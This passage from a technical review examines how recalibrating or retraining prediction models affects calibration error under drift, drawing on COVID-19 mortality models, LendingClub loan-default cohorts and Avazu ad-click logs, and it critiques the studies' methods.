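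Levy and colleagues chose the window length and the alarm threshold by rerunning the simulation on data up to November 2021. Most patients in the final evaluation were therefore also in the tuning data, so the reported errors are somewhat too low. The gap between 0.119 and 0.016 is too wide for this overlap to explain much of it.

### How quickly the alarm responds

A fixed window delays both the alarm and the correction. Suppose the window holds 2,000 patients and mortality suddenly drops by 10 percentage points at every level of risk. After 500 new patients, a quarter of the window is affected and the average error is 2.5 points, too small to trigger an alarm. After 1,000, the error is 5 points and the alarm goes off. But half the patients in the window still come from before the drop, so the update lowers the predictions by only 5 points. After 1,500, the predictions are 5 points too high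 for the new patients and 5 points too low for the remaining old ones. These errors partly cancel, so the average error is 2.5 points and there is no alarm. A second alarm goes off after 2,000 patients and leads to a full correction, but doctors must wait another 28 days to use it.

The window advanced by about 1,100 patients a month on average, and faster during waves. The Veterans Affairs detector shortens this kind of delay by discarding cases from before the change.

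Davis's group has also used its updating test in a system with continuous monitoring, for a model of kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation. Over six years, the system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, according to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. The updated model's predictions were better calibrated than those of the original, which overestimated risk.

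### When the next wave is unlike the last

Recalibration failed badly for a different COVID-19 model. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) predicted the risk of catching COVID-19 and dying of it within 70 days, using the records of one million British adults. They fitted a survival model to data from January to April 2020 and updated it every three months on data from the latest period. The table shows the calibration intercept on the period after each update. An intercept of *a* means that there were roughly e^a times as many deaths as predicted.

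| Test period | No update | New baseline risk | Refit | Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| February to April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

In the winter wave, the recalibrated model predicted too few deaths by a factor of about 24, and the frozen model by a factor of 1.75. Recalibration had set the model's level of risk using the quiet months of August to October, when the frozen model predicted about eight times too many deaths. Recalibration corrects for the previous period's error, so it improves predictions when that error persists and worsens them when it reverses, as it did here.

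Refitting and Bayesian updating avoided the failure that winter, perhaps because, from the first update on, those models included the rate of recent cases in each region, which the original model lacked. Recalibration cannot add a predictor, so only the other two methods could raise their predictions as infections rose. But in the following period, both of those models predicted about three times as many deaths as occurred, and the frozen model had the best intercept.

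The Northwell models had an easier task because they predicted deaths among patients already in hospital with COVID-19, whereas the outcome the British model predicted also depended on how many people became infected.

### Simulated survival data with and without drift

Tanner and colleagues also ran simulations in which they controlled the drift. In each, they fitted a survival model to 10,000 people and then simulated five quarters of new data. They repeated each scenario 600 times. They compared the frozen model with three ways of updating it every quarter: re-estimating the baseline risk, refitting the model, and combining the old coefficients with the new data in a Bayesian update. They also tried recalibrating or refitting the model only once, at one of seven possible times.

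In two scenarios, only the event rate changed, falling from 5% to 2% a year or rising from 5% to 8%. The frozen model's calibration intercept moved further from zero each quarter, while all the updating methods kept it closer to zero. One-off updates worked well in some quarters, but quarterly updates were better overall. This is one of the few direct comparisons of one-off and repeated correction. It is unsurprising that quarterly updates did better here, because the event rate kept moving in the same direction.

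Recalibration was less effective when a new treatment reached more people each quarter. In simulations with a different group of patients each month, the frozen model's intercept was between −0.58 and −1.18 in the last three quarters. Quarterly recalibration reduced the error to between −0.25 and −0.33, and refitting and Bayesian updating almost eliminated it. Those two methods could estimate the treatment's effect, while recalibration could only lower everyone's risk by the same factor.

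Refitting lost this advantage when the treatment was also available to people with an uncommon illness. Some groups had so few events that the researchers could refit the model in only 5 to 32% of the simulated datasets, depending on the quarter, and kept the previous version in the rest. The average intercepts were then worse with refitting (between −0.45 and −0.85) than with recalibration (between −0.18 and −0.55).

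When the event rate was constant, every form of updating left the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than not updating did. Each update replaced estimates from a large dataset with estimates from a smaller one. The original data contained about 500 events. Three months of follow-up on 10,000 people contains about 125, which gives the estimated event rate a typical chance error of 9%. In the simulations with new patients each month, three months had only about 25 events, for an error of 20%. Averages over 600 repetitions hide much of this error because errors in opposite directions cancel, but a hospital would be left with the full error of its own update.

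When an intercept is updated on n patients with event rate π, the typical chance error in log odds is about 1/√(nπ(1 − π)). The update should improve the overall level of the predictions if drift has shifted that level by more than the chance error. For one quarter of lung transplants, the chance error is 0.14 and the fall in mortality amounts to a shift of 0.35. For a window of 2,000 COVID-19 patients, the error is about 0.07 and the shift about 0.89. Both shifts are well above the chance error, though the lung transplant shift would not have been after only a year or two of the same slow decline.

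In the student surveys, updating the intercept helped in 2017 but not in 2021. Ma and colleagues' standard for close calibration required, among other things, an intercept between −0.10 and 0.10. In 2017 the frozen score had an intercept of −0.27 and so failed the standard. After an intercept update on 1,000 students, which had a chance error of about 0.12, the score met the standard in 88% of repetitions. In 2021 the frozen score had an intercept of 0.03 and already met the standard, but after the same kind of update it did so in only 84% of repetitions.

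## Loan defaults from 2010 to 2018 with a new isotonic map each year

A large lender may issue more than 100,000 loans a year. That is far more cases than three months of lung transplants provide, and enough to refit a whole isotonic map instead of one or two parameters. Rahman and Tabassum tested yearly isotonic recalibration on loans from LendingClub, a US company that matched borrowers with investors online. Their data cover 1,347,681 loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, of which 20% ended in default.

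They trained a boosted-tree model on the loans issued before 2010, using ten facts known at the time of application, such as income, credit score and the purpose of the loan. They then compared four policies on the nine yearly cohorts from 2010 to 2018:

- no update;
- yearly recalibration, with a new isotonic map fitted on the previous year's loans;
- yearly retraining on the loans of the previous three years;
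- a drift-triggered rule that recalibrates or retrains only when certain measures cross a threshold.

They set the cost of a recalibration at 1 and that of a retraining at 5.

| Policy | Mean ECE | Mean AUC | Mean Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.035 | 0.608 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.026 | 0.608 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.025 | 0.661 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
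| Drift-triggered rule | 0.032 | 0.641 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration achieved 87% of retraining's reduction in mean ECE at a fifth of the cost, but none of its gain in AUC. It achieved only 28% of retraining's reduction in the Brier score, which also improves with better ranking.

Retraining may have improved ranking mostly for reasons other than keeping up with drift. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* uses the same dataset. Its boosted model trained on 2013 loans had an AUC of 0.659 on 2016 loans, close to the average of 0.661 for yearly retraining. Training on 2016 loans instead raised the AUC by only 0.008 to 0.016, depending on the model. Rahman and Tabassum's frozen model probably ranked borrowers poorly because it was trained on loans from the company's first two and a half years. A single retraining on more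 loans might have been enough. The drift-triggered rule retrained once and achieved 62% of the gain in AUC.

### Lower average error but larger swings

The volatility column shows how much a policy's results changed from year to year. With A_t for the AUC in year t, C_t for the ECE and T for the number of years,

V = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ (|A_t − A_(t−1)| + |C_t − C_(t−1)|)

where the sum runs from the second year to the last. Yearly recalibration raised V from 0.032 to 0.042. Since it changed the mean AUC by only 0.0003, nearly all of the increase must come from larger changes in ECE.

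Higher volatility does not necessarily mean worse probabilities, because V counts a fall in ECE as much as a rise. Suppose a model starts out calibrated to a default rate of 15%, and that each year's recalibration sets the average prediction to the previous year's default rate. The table shows the size of the error, in percentage points, after a lasting and a temporary rise in defaults:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Mean error | Mean yearly change |
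|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default rate, lasting rise** | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% | 20% | | |
| Frozen model | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Default rate, temporary rise** | 15% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 15% | | |
| Frozen model | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

After the lasting rise, the recalibrated model is never worse than the frozen model and is better in two of the years, but its volatility is twice as high. The frozen model is more stable only because its probabilities stay inaccurate. The loan study also found that recalibration gave a lower mean error and higher volatility.

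Volatility can still matter to a lender. Rahman and Tabassum point out that a sudden shift in scores may force a lender to ask risk committees and regulators to approve its lending thresholds again. But V may not reflect such a shift, because ECE doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low.

### Noise or lag

Rahman and Tabassum suggest that yearly recalibration was volatile because a flexible map fitted on a single year can overreact to short-term noise. Lag is another possible cause, because each map corrects for the previous year's conditions and so is wrong whenever conditions change. In the invented example, which contains no noise, lag alone doubles the volatility.

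Chance probably played a small part, at least in the later years, because the cohorts were large. The 2013 cohort has 134,804 loans and a default rate of 15.6%, with a typical error from chance of 0.1 percentage points. A block of the map that held 1% of those loans would have a typical error of one point. Blocks can be smaller than that, and Nyberg and Klami showed how unreliable small blocks are, but they contribute little to ECE. Chance mattered more in the first years, when LendingClub was much smaller. In a cohort of 5,000 loans, the overall default rate would have a typical error of 0.5 points, and the rate in each of ten equal blocks would have one of about 1.6 points.

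The lag from using the previous year's map could have produced errors as large as those observed. In this dataset, the default rate rose from 15.6% for loans issued in 2013 to 23.3% for those issued in 2016, an average of 2.6 percentage points a year. If the mix of scores stays the same, last year's map gives an average prediction equal to last year's default rate, so ECE is at least as large as the change in that rate. Lag alone would therefore give an average ECE of at least 0.026 over those three years. The nine-year mean with yearly recalibration was also 0.026.

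The results for retraining fit this explanation less well. The retrained models used loans that were on average two years older than the test loans, while the recalibration map used loans one year older. A steady rise in defaults should therefore have made the retrained models' predictions worse, but their mean ECE was slightly lower. Training on three years of loans may have smoothed out chance and temporary conditions, or the models may have predicted part of the rise in defaults from changes in the borrowers' characteristics.

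Four tests on the same loans could separate chance from lag:

| Test | If chance dominates | If lag dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Fit each map on a random half of the previous year's loans | Error rises | Error hardly changes |
| Fit on half of a year's loans and test on the other half | Error remains | Error almost disappears |
| Update only the intercept each year | Error falls | Error hardly changes |
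| Compare the direction of the error with the change in the default rate | No relation | Predictions too low when defaults rise, too high when they fall |

The audit protocol paper comes close to combining the second and third tests. Before recalibration, its models' ECE was 0.071 to 0.081, about the same as the 0.077 rise in the default rate. Recalibration removed most of this error by changing only the intercept to match the 2016 default rate. The error was therefore mainly in the overall level of the predictions, which can be estimated with almost no chance error from a cohort of this size. This again favours lag, though the paper did not test a map from the previous year.

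*Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) raised the same question for several consumer credit datasets. Isotonic regression improved the calibration of logistic regression in more than 75% of cases, but recalibration made some other models worse. The paper suggests that there may have been too little calibration data, or that it may have differed too much from the test data, and leaves it to later research to determine which. Recalibration also sometimes raised ECE on the advertising traffic that Liu studied.

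The reported cost of 9 implies nine recalibrations, one for each year from 2010 to 2018. The study must therefore have fitted the 2010 isotonic map to loans from 2009, on which the model had trained, so this map probably made the predictions for 2010 too extreme. If ECE was high in 2010 for this reason and then fell in 2011, the drop would raise volatility for a reason unrelated to drift.

### Nine cohorts and eight changes

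With nine cohorts, volatility is an average of only eight year-to-year changes in ECE. The difference in volatility between yearly recalibration and no update is 0.010 per change, or 0.081 in total. One bad year could account for all of it, because if ECE were about 0.04 higher that year than in the years before and after, the rise and the fall would each add about 0.04 to the total.

Rahman and Tabassum give 95% bootstrap intervals for V of 0.033 to 0.078 with no update and 0.036 to 0.118 with yearly recalibration. The intervals overlap too much to tell which policy is more volatile. They are also doubtful, because the measured value for no update, 0.032, lies below its own interval. The bootstrap draws nine years at random with replacement. If it kept them in date order, skipping or repeating years could never raise V above its original value. It must therefore have put the years out of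 order, so that 2018 might come straight after 2010, and the intervals largely reflect changes between non-consecutive years.

The frozen model's calibration error was also spread unevenly across the years, which the means don't show. Rahman and Tabassum set one of their alarm levels at the 80th percentile of the model's yearly ECE, which was 0.094. At least two of the nine years must have had an ECE that high, and the other seven averaged at most 0.018. Yearly recalibration reduced the sum of the nine yearly ECEs by 0.082. If it reduced the combined ECE of the two worst years by more than that, it must have increased the combined ECE of the other seven.

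### Updating only when drift is large

A rule that updates the model only in bad years might avoid that harm. The one that Rahman and Tabassum propose starts with a drift signal, which measures how far a year's applicants differ from those of recent years, usually the previous three. For each numeric input, it takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). For each categorical input, it takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is larger the more the shares of the categories differ. The signal is the mean of the two averages. The rule combines it with the current ECE and AUC:

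| Drift signal | Calibration and ranking | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | None |
| Moderate | ECE below its alarm level | None |
| Moderate | ECE at or above its alarm level | Recalibrate |
| High | Neither measure at its alarm level | Retrain |
| High | Either measure at its alarm level | Retrain, then recalibrate |

The first row shows a weakness in the rule. If a recession makes every kind of borrower more likely to default but the mix of applicants stays the same, the drift signal stays low. The rule then does nothing, however large the calibration error becomes, even though recalibration alone might fix it.

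The reported results also depend on hindsight. Rahman and Tabassum set the alarm levels from the frozen model's results over the same nine years used for the test. They then tried 69 pairs of drift thresholds, which led to 23 different outcomes, and kept the one with the lowest volatility among those with a cost of at most 15. A lender choosing thresholds in 2010 could not have known these results. The best of 23 candidates is also likely to look better on the years used to select it than on new ones, and its volatility was only 0.002 below that of yearly retraining.

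The cost comparison is uncertain too. One retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7, but the reported cost is 12. The extra 5 may be for training the original model, which is not included in the cost of the no-update policy.

The selected policy was worse calibrated than a cheaper one with the same number of retrainings:

| Triggered policy | Retrainings | Recalibrations | Mean ECE | Volatility | Mean AUC |
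|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest reported | 1 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.641 |
| Selected | 1 | 2 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.641 |

The extra recalibration added about five percentage points to the total ECE over nine years, but it lowered volatility by 18%, so the selection favoured it. Downside volatility, which counts only the years in which results got worse, was the same for both policies, so it did not reflect the higher calibration error.

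Stale maps may explain the harm, because under the triggered policies an isotonic map stays in place until the next update, which may be years later. Another possible explanation is that the map was fitted right after the retraining, and therefore on the most recent year's loans, which were also in the new model's training data.

These long-lived maps are the study's closest approximation to one-off calibration, so its results cannot show how much of the improvement under yearly recalibration came from refreshing the map. The study also did not test both retraining and recalibrating every year, which might have combined the better ranking with a more up-to-date average.

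### Outcomes that arrive years later

A lender could not have recalibrated each year as the study describes, because some of the outcomes the study used would not have been known yet. The map for 2014 used the final outcomes of loans issued in 2013, which were at most a year old at the start of 2014. LendingClub's standard personal loans ran for three or five years, and borrowers could repay early without a penalty, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2016. More than 70% were three-year loans, according to *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020). Some outcomes of the 2013 loans would therefore not be known until the end of 2016 for three-year loans and the end of 2018 for five-year loans.

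Rahman and Tabassum assume that the outcomes of all loans issued in a year are known by the end of that year, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. The assumption affects retraining in the same way as recalibration. It also affects the original model, which was trained on the final outcomes of loans issued as late as December 2009. The study therefore shows what yearly updates could achieve if a lender knew loan outcomes much earlier than it does.

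If the lender waited for complete outcomes, the lag would be much longer. At the start of 2017, the latest complete cohort of three-year loans was from 2013. The default rate in this dataset rose by 7.7 percentage points between the 2013 and 2016 cohorts, so a map based on 2013 could have been badly out of date by the time it was first used.

Using only the defaults seen so far creates a different error, because many defaults have not happened yet. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) trained mortgage default classifiers on such provisional outcomes in *Drift or Immaturity?*. The classifiers' predicted default rates for the six most recent yearly cohorts were too low, with a median error of 59 to 66%. An isotonic map fitted on the same outcomes would have the same bias unless the lender corrected for later defaults.

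### How unfinished loans distort the default rate

Some of the apparent drift may come from how the dataset was built. *Lending Club loan dataset for granting models* (2024) keeps only loans that had already ended in full repayment or default, about 60% of the original records. The last payment in the original data was in March 2019, according to *Dynamic Ensemble Learning for Credit Scoring* (2020). The dataset leaves out many three-year loans issued in 2016 and most of those issued in 2017 and 2018, because they were still running at that date.

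This changes the default rate even if borrowers' behaviour stays the same. Suppose that out of 100 three-year loans, 15 eventually default, 40 are repaid early and 45 are repaid on schedule at the end. The share of defaults among finished loans then depends on when the analyst looks:

| Time since the loans were issued | Defaulted | Repaid | Default rate among finished loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 20 | 13% |
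| Just under 3 years | 15 | 40 | 27% |
| Over 3 years | 15 | 85 | 15% |

The default rate is too high shortly before the loans end because borrowers who repay on schedule are not yet counted. It can be too low for very recent loans, where early repayments outnumber defaults by a wider margin. Turiel and Aste (2019), in *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence*, saw a clear fall in defaults among the latest LendingClub loans in their data. They excluded those loans because most had not had time to default and would have biased the test set.

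Data on finished loans suggest that the 2016 default rate of 23.3% is too high. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) uses 894,013 three-year LendingClub loans issued between January 2013 and May 2017, with data up to 2020, by which time all of them should have ended. Only 12.2% had defaulted. If three-year loans made up 70% of the loans issued in 2016 and defaulted at that rate, the overall rate could reach 23.3% only if 49% of the five-year loans defaulted, which seems implausibly high.

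But part of the rise was real. Future Nexus' *Lending Club publishes vintage performance data* compares three-year loans at the same age, which removes this distortion. After 19 months, cumulative losses on 2015 loans were 0.4 percentage points higher than on 2014 loans and 0.8 points higher than on 2013 loans. The audit protocol paper concludes that the dataset cannot be used to separate a real change in borrowers from the effect of leaving out unfinished loans, because it records neither each loan's length nor the date it ended.

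Both the benefit of yearly recalibration and its volatility are therefore uncertain. Some of the isotonic maps may have reflected the share of loans missing from each cohort rather than borrowers' risk. Most loans in the last two cohorts were unfinished, which could have caused large swings in ECE.

A fairer test would use only three-year loans and only outcomes known when each map is fitted. All three-year loans issued in 2009 had ended by the start of 2013, and those issued in 2013 had ended by the start of 2017. An analyst could therefore test cohorts from 2013 to early 2017, each with a map fitted on loans issued four years earlier. Also testing every cohort with the 2009 map would show whether refitting still helps when the outcomes are so old.

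## Advertising clicks recalibrated on the latest hours

Lenders may wait years for outcomes, whereas an advertising platform usually learns within minutes whether someone clicked on an ad. It can therefore recalibrate on data that are only hours old. Liu tested how well this works on a log from the advertising company Avazu. The log covers 40.4 million impressions (single displays of an ad) between 21 and 30 October 2014. Users clicked on 17% of them.

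### Why bidders need the probability itself

Google runs an auction to decide which ads appear on its search pages, in what order and at what price. Important inputs include the advertisers' bids and the estimated probability that the user will click on each ad (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013, *Ad Click Prediction*). An ad's score is typically its bid multiplied by this probability, which McMahan and Muralidharan (2012) describe in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* as an estimate of the value of showing the ad.

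A model can rank ads correctly by click probability and still cause the wrong ad to win. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per click for an ad with a true click probability of 2%, and another bids 50 cents for an ad with a probability of 7%. Showing the first ad is worth 4 cents, and the second 3.5 cents. If both predictions are half a percentage point too low, the estimated values fall to 3 cents and 3.25 cents, so the second ad wins even though the AUC is unchanged.

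Advertisers also use click probabilities to pace their spending. Their software compares the predicted and actual click rates, then spends the budget faster or slower.

### Calibration error from day to day

Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, which can learn how features such as the site, app and device combine. Liu trained one set of models on data from 21 to 25 October and tested it on each of the next four days. For a second set, Liu moved the training and test periods one day later. Liu repeated all the training three times with different random seeds.

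The table shows the logistic regression's ECE without recalibration, averaged over the three runs:

| Test day | Click rate | Trained 21–25 October | Trained 22–26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 26 October | 18.1% | 0.0091 | |
| Monday 27 October | 18.2% | 0.0116 | 0.0095 |
| Tuesday 28 October | 15.2% | 0.0082 | 0.0099 |
| Wednesday 29 October | 15.7% | 0.0057 | 0.0073 |
| Thursday 30 October | 16.9% | | 0.0107 |

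ECE did not grow steadily with distance from the training period for any model, as Liu had expected it to. The logistic regression trained on the earlier period was best calibrated on the last test day. The date alone does not explain the pattern either, because on 28 and 29 October the model trained on more recent data had an ECE 20 to 27% higher than the one trained on earlier data. The neural networks' results varied so much between runs that their daily patterns are unreliable.

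The frozen models' predictions also adjusted to a large change in the base rate. The click rate fell by 2.9 percentage points between Monday and Tuesday. In Liu's first run, the average prediction of the logistic regression trained on the earlier period fell by 2.5 points, from 17.4% to 14.9%. Its inputs include the site, app, device and hour, which probably captured most of the change in traffic. The remaining 0.5 points appeared as a change in the average error.

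### How a random split hid the error

Research on click prediction usually uses random splits, so Liu also trained and tested the models on a random split of all ten days. The logistic regression's ECE was 38 to 45% lower on this split than on 26 October, the first day after the earlier training period. In the first run, it was 0.0051 on the random split and 0.0092 on 26 October.

The difference in the amount of training data cannot fully explain this. The random split had 20% more training data than the earlier period but only 1% more than the later one. In the first run, the random split still understated the logistic regression's ECE by about half compared with the first test day after the later period. The AUC on the random split was almost the same as on that day, so an evaluator who checked only the AUC would have seen no problem with the split.

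For the neural networks on 26 October, the random split's ECE ranged from 45% too low to 4% too high across runs. In each run, the random split gave the lower ECE in 20 to 23 of the 24 comparisons across all models and test days. The random split therefore usually understates ECE, but the error varies too much for a fixed adjustment to correct it.

### Recalibrating on six hours of clicks

Liu fitted isotonic regression and Platt scaling on the six hours before each test period, which for most test days ran from 18:00 to midnight the previous evening. On the first test day after each training period, Liu instead fitted them on the first six hours of that day and tested them on the rest. The fitting windows contained between 620,000 and 1 million impressions. Three models, four test days, two training periods and two recalibration methods gave 48 recalibrations per run.

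In the first run, isotonic regression reduced ECE the most for DCN-v2 on 27 October, by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038. But ECE rose in 14 to 17 of the 48 recalibrations, depending on the run. The worst was Platt scaling of the logistic regression on 29 October, which raised ECE by 107%, from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

The average errors before recalibration explain much of this. The table gives them in percentage points for the logistic regression in the first run, with a minus sign where predictions were too low. The "left over" column is the test-day error minus the fitting-window error, a rough estimate of the error that remains after recalibration.

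| Training period and test day | Error in window | Error on test day | Left over | ECE, no update | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, 26 October | −0.33 | −0.44 | −0.11 | 0.0092 | 0.0082 | 0.0037 |
| Earlier, 27 October | −0.74 | −0.80 | −0.06 | 0.0118 | 0.0078 | 0.0103 |
| Earlier, 28 October | −0.36 | −0.31 | +0.05 | 0.0084 | 0.0071 | 0.0112 |
| Earlier, 29 October | −0.71 | +0.31 | +1.02 | 0.0054 | 0.0112 | 0.0100 |
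| Later, 27 October | −0.71 | −0.91 | −0.20 | 0.0097 | 0.0064 | 0.0069 |
| Later, 28 October | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0.0101 | 0.0091 | 0.0127 |
| Later, 29 October | −1.01 | +0.07 | +1.08 | 0.0072 | 0.0129 | 0.0102 |
| Later, 30 October | −1.34 | −0.58 | +0.76 | 0.0108 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |

In the worst case, the model's predictions were 0.71 percentage points too low on the evening of 28 October, so the recalibration map raised them by about that much. But on 29 October the predictions were already 0.31 points too high before recalibration, so the map made them about 1.02 points too high. This is close to the ECE of 0.0112 (1.12 points) after Platt scaling.

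This error is too large to be due to chance. The window has about 1 million impressions, so chance typically shifts the average click rate by only 0.04 percentage points. The map was accurate for the evening traffic, but the next day's traffic was different.

Both maps made calibration worse in the three rows where the left-over error is larger than the original error, and Platt scaling improved it in the other five. Isotonic regression raised ECE on 28 October for both training periods, although the average error fell. A flexible map can also fit errors that occur at particular scores only in the evening, and then apply the wrong corrections during the day.

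Liu tested the same explanation on all 48 recalibrations by predicting harm wherever the left-over error was larger than the original error. This prediction was correct for 42 of them in the first run and 46 in the second. In the third run it was correct for only 33, while always predicting no harm would have been correct for 31. A platform could not use this rule in advance, because it requires the test day's error.

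For the neural networks, 25 of the 32 changes in ECE in the first run could have been due to differences between training runs. The logistic regression's results were much more stable, and recalibration raised its ECE in the same 8 of 16 cases in every run.

Recalibration had little to correct, because without it no model had an ECE above 0.012 on any test day in the first run. Even after the worst recalibration, the logistic regression was about as well calibrated on 29 October as it had been on 27 October without any update. Recalibration never changed log loss by more than 0.0009, and in 9 of the 48 cases log loss moved in the opposite direction to ECE.

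### Twelve hours worked better than six or twenty-four

Liu then varied the fitting window from 1 to 24 hours. To keep the test data the same, this comparison left out the first test day after each training period, so 36 recalibrations remained per run. The table shows how many of them raised ECE, with the totals for each kind of map over all three runs:

| Window | Median impressions | Harmful in each run, of 36 | Isotonic, of 54 | Platt, of 54 |
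|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90,000 | 15, 15, 18 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 hours | 280,000 | 16, 16, 20 | 29 | 23 |
| 6 hours | 740,000 | 13, 14, 17 | 25 | 19 |
| 12 hours | 1,860,000 | 4, 5, 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 24 hours | 3,830,000 | 9, 11, 11 | 9 | 22 |

Twelve hours was the safest window. In the first run, isotonic regression with this window lowered mean ECE from 0.0076 to 0.0043 for the earlier training period and from 0.0090 to 0.0058 for the later one. In the worst case from the six-hour test, Platt scaling raised ECE by 0.0058, compared with 0.0001 using a twelve-hour window and 0.0022 using a 24-hour window.

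The errors seem to have varied with the time of day. The usual trade-off between chance error and lag does not explain the pattern across windows. Even a single hour contained about 90,000 impressions, so the typical chance error in its average click rate was 0.13 percentage points. If the click rate had drifted steadily, the newest hour should have been one of the best windows.

### More hours or more impressions

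A twelve-hour window contains both more hours and more impressions than a one-hour window. To separate the two, Liu drew random samples from each twelve-hour window, each with only as many impressions as the one-hour window, or about 5% of the total. The table shows the results for the first run:

| Fitting data | Mean change in ECE | Harmful, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| All impressions from the last hour | −0.0001 | 15 |
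| 5% sample from the last twelve hours | −0.0021 | 4 |
| All impressions from the last twelve hours | −0.0024 | 4 |

Over the three runs, the small samples gave 88% of the extra improvement that came from using the full twelve-hour window instead of the one-hour window. The wider span of hours therefore mattered much more than the number of impressions. Using the small samples saves little computing time, because fitting a map on all twelve hours took only about a second.

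One possible reason is that neighbouring hours share the same error, so six evening hours give little more information than one about the error for a whole day. A twelve-hour window also includes the afternoon. If the hourly errors were independent, going from one hour to six should have helped a lot, and it hardly did.

Liu looked at this more closely by fitting maps on different six-hour parts of the previous day, again in the first run:

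| Fitting window on the previous day | Median age before the test day | Mean change in ECE | Harmful, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 to midnight | 3 hours | −0.0003 | 13 |
| 12:00 to 18:00 | 9 hours | −0.0018 | 8 |
| 6:00 to 12:00 | 15 hours | +0.0004 | 19 |
| Midnight to 6:00 | 21 hours | +0.0004 | 15 |

The afternoon alone gave about three-quarters of the improvement from the full twelve hours. The night and morning maps did harm on average. A 24-hour window adds those hours, which may be why it did worse than the twelve-hour one.

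However, the afternoon windows were also the largest, with a median of 1.22 million impressions, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of age and time of day. Fitting recalibration maps on equally large afternoon samples from one, two and three days earlier would isolate the effect of age. Fitting them on complete days would show whether time of day still matters once the window covers every hour.

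The best window might also differ on other dates. Liu compared the five window lengths on the same days used to report their results, and the two training periods share most of their test days. The three runs show that the result does not depend on the random seed, but none of them used new traffic.

### Choosing when to recalibrate and with which map

Since recalibration sometimes does harm, a platform might want to use it only when the model is clearly miscalibrated. Liu tried a rule that applies isotonic regression only if the model's ECE in the six-hour fitting window is above a threshold. Liu chose the threshold, 0.0061, using the earlier training period and then applied it to the later one. The table gives the mean ECE in the first run over all four test days:

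| Policy | Earlier training period | Later training period |
|---|---|---|
| Never recalibrate | 0.0076 | 0.0083 |
| Always use Platt scaling | 0.0074 | 0.0075 |
| Always use isotonic regression | 0.0064 | 0.0081 |
| Use isotonic regression above the threshold | 0.0063 | 0.0082 |

The rule did no better than always using isotonic regression. A model's ECE in the window correlated only weakly with its ECE on the test day (about 0.39). ECE also doesn't measure the direction of the error, which determined whether the logistic regression's corrections helped. Two of four versions of rules based on the direction of the error did slightly better, but the improvement was within the variation between runs.

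Isotonic regression had the lower mean ECE for the earlier training period, and Platt scaling had the lower mean ECE for the later one. Most of Platt scaling's advantage in the later period came from the first test day, when Liu fitted the calibration maps on the hours between midnight and 6:00.

With a twelve-hour window, the better method varied less. On the later test days, isotonic regression reduced ECE by about twice as much as Platt scaling for both training periods. Liu did not test the threshold rule with that window, so it is unclear whether a rule is needed once the window covers enough hours.

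### Why profit barely changed

Liu also simulated how recalibration affected a bidder's profit. Each click was worth 1, and the bidder offered the predicted click probability for each impression. A winning bidder paid the market price, which Liu drew at random. Recalibration on six hours of data changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. Profit and ECE usually moved in opposite directions.

Small effects are to be expected in this kind of auction. Suppose an impression is worth p, the bidder offers b, and f(p) is the density of market prices near p. The error matters only if the market price lies between p and b, so the expected loss is approximately

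½ × f(p) × (b − p)²

Under Liu's price distribution, a bidder whose estimate of a 17% click probability is off by one percentage point loses about 0.2% of profit. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Even an isotonic map fitted on the test day's own clicks, which no bidder could have in advance, raised profit by a median of only 0.15 per 1,000 impressions.

The same error can matter more in other uses, such as forecasting total clicks. If a model predicts a click rate of 18% when the true rate is 17%, the forecast will be about 6% too high. Liu's simulation did not cover click forecasts, budget pacing or minimum prices.

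Improvements on live platforms may also be larger. *MBCT* (2022) reports great business value from a calibration method that improved an offline error measure by only about 0.8%. But that method uses each case's features as well as its score, so the results do not show what an ordinary calibration map would achieve.

### Recalibration on other advertising data

In *Field-aware Calibration*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2020) had already found that recalibration could be harmful on the Avazu log. They trained a neural network on the first six days, fitted calibration maps on the next two and tested them on the last two. To measure error, they took the difference between predicted and actual clicks for each site as a percentage of the actual clicks, then averaged over sites, weighted by impressions.

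By this measure, isotonic regression raised the error from 12.9% to 18.6%, and Platt scaling raised it to 15.2%. Log loss hardly changed. Continuing to train the network on the same two days of data lowered the error to 11.2% and raised the AUC from 0.744 to 0.750. So the recent data were useful, but not for a correction based only on the score. A correction that also took the site into account reduced the error to 8.8%.

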